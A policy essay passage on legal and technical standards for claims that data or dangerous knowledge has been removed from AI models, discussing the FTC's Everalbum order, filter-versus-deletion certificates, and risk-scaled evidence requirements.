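The order does not mention unlearning, but it would have been hard to comply with by using an approximate method, because its definition depends on how the company developed a model, not on what the model reveals. On a plain reading, if a company trained a model on the photos and then changed it by gradient ascent, it still developed that model partly with the photos, even if the model passes every membership test. The same seems true of a model with a small proved ε, and of the shared weights in a jointly trained model after the developer removes a module. The definition would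 not cover a base model that stayed frozen throughout, or an adapter trained from scratch on other data. A company facing a similar order would need records of how it trained each model.

The FTC's power over deceptive claims reaches further because it does not depend on a special rule about AI. If a company tells customers that it has deleted their data from a model when it has only unloaded an adapter, the FTC could judge the claim by what an ordinary customer would take it to mean. The final order against Everalbum also barred the company from misrepresenting how it deletes information, according to the law firm Weil. The FTC would not need a definition of unlearning to show that a statement was false, but companies cannot learn from the Everalbum order which method would be good enough.

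### Safety claims that other people rely on

A false claim that dangerous knowledge has been removed from a model can do harm even if nobody complains, because others may drop their own precautions. A service's operators may turn off a filter that seems to have nothing left to block. Another company may build a chemistry tutor on the model and skip its own tests. A developer may decide the weights are safe to publish.

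Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model answers 50% of skilled attempts to obtain dangerous information, and an output filter stops 99% of those answers, so 0.5% of attempts succeed. Unlearning then lowers the model's rate to 40%. If the filter stays and works as well as before, 0.4% of attempts succeed, a modest improvement. If someone removes the filter because they wrongly believe, from the certificate, that the knowledge is gone, 40% succeed, which is 80 times the rate before unlearning.

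A model with downloadable weights has no such backup, and an expiry date protects no one once people have copied the weights. A claim about such a model has to allow for anything people may later do to it, so researchers have looked for protection inside the weights.

O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, used the phrase "tamper-resistant safeguards" in the title of their 2025 paper on data filtering. Their results support the word "resistant", but not a claim that nobody can get help with biology from the model, because including a relevant passage in the prompt was enough to get that help.

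Shilov and colleagues, in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Roland and colleagues also avoided presenting their removals as complete. All these statements concern research models of at most 6.9 billion weights and are not promises about a product. If a developer relies on one of these methods for a larger model, a reviewer should ask for recovery tests on that model and ask what the developer would do differently if the knowledge came back. A developer that would change nothing has other safeguards that do not depend on the claim, but one that would not have published the weights needs much stronger evidence for it.

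### Would strict standards block useful measures?

Developers may reply that nobody can prove total removal from a large model, and that insisting on it will reduce safety, because a developer who gets no credit for filtering training data or suppressing an answer may do neither. This is a strong argument. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, filtering made dangerous knowledge much harder to restore, which would stop many people even if it did not stop a well-funded laboratory. A filter that keeps the customer's phone number out of answers also protects her from most strangers while the company trains a new adapter.

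But the ten questions require evidence for whatever the company claims, not total removal, and a company can answer all of them with a certificate for suppression. If the company in the filter example had honestly certified that 40% of skilled attempts still worked, nobody would have had a reason to remove the filter, and it would have kept its full value as a partial measure.

The reply is stronger on cost, because a small company may be unable to pay for repeated retraining or an outside auditor, and a competitor that simply writes "deleted" may look better to customers. The evidence required should therefore depend on what could go wrong. A hash and a short list of exclusions may be enough for ordinary support transcripts. A developer that wants to publish weights with dangerous knowledge supposedly removed should pay for independent tests of whether that knowledge can be recovered. Regulators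 also have to act against false claims, or careful companies will lose business to those that make them.

The law can reward partial measures without calling them removal. The proposed Article 9(5), for example, would require protection when removal is disproportionate. But the company is the first to judge what is disproportionate, and it has an interest in the answer. An authority should therefore ask for the estimated cost of retraining and reject any certificate that describes a filter as deletion.
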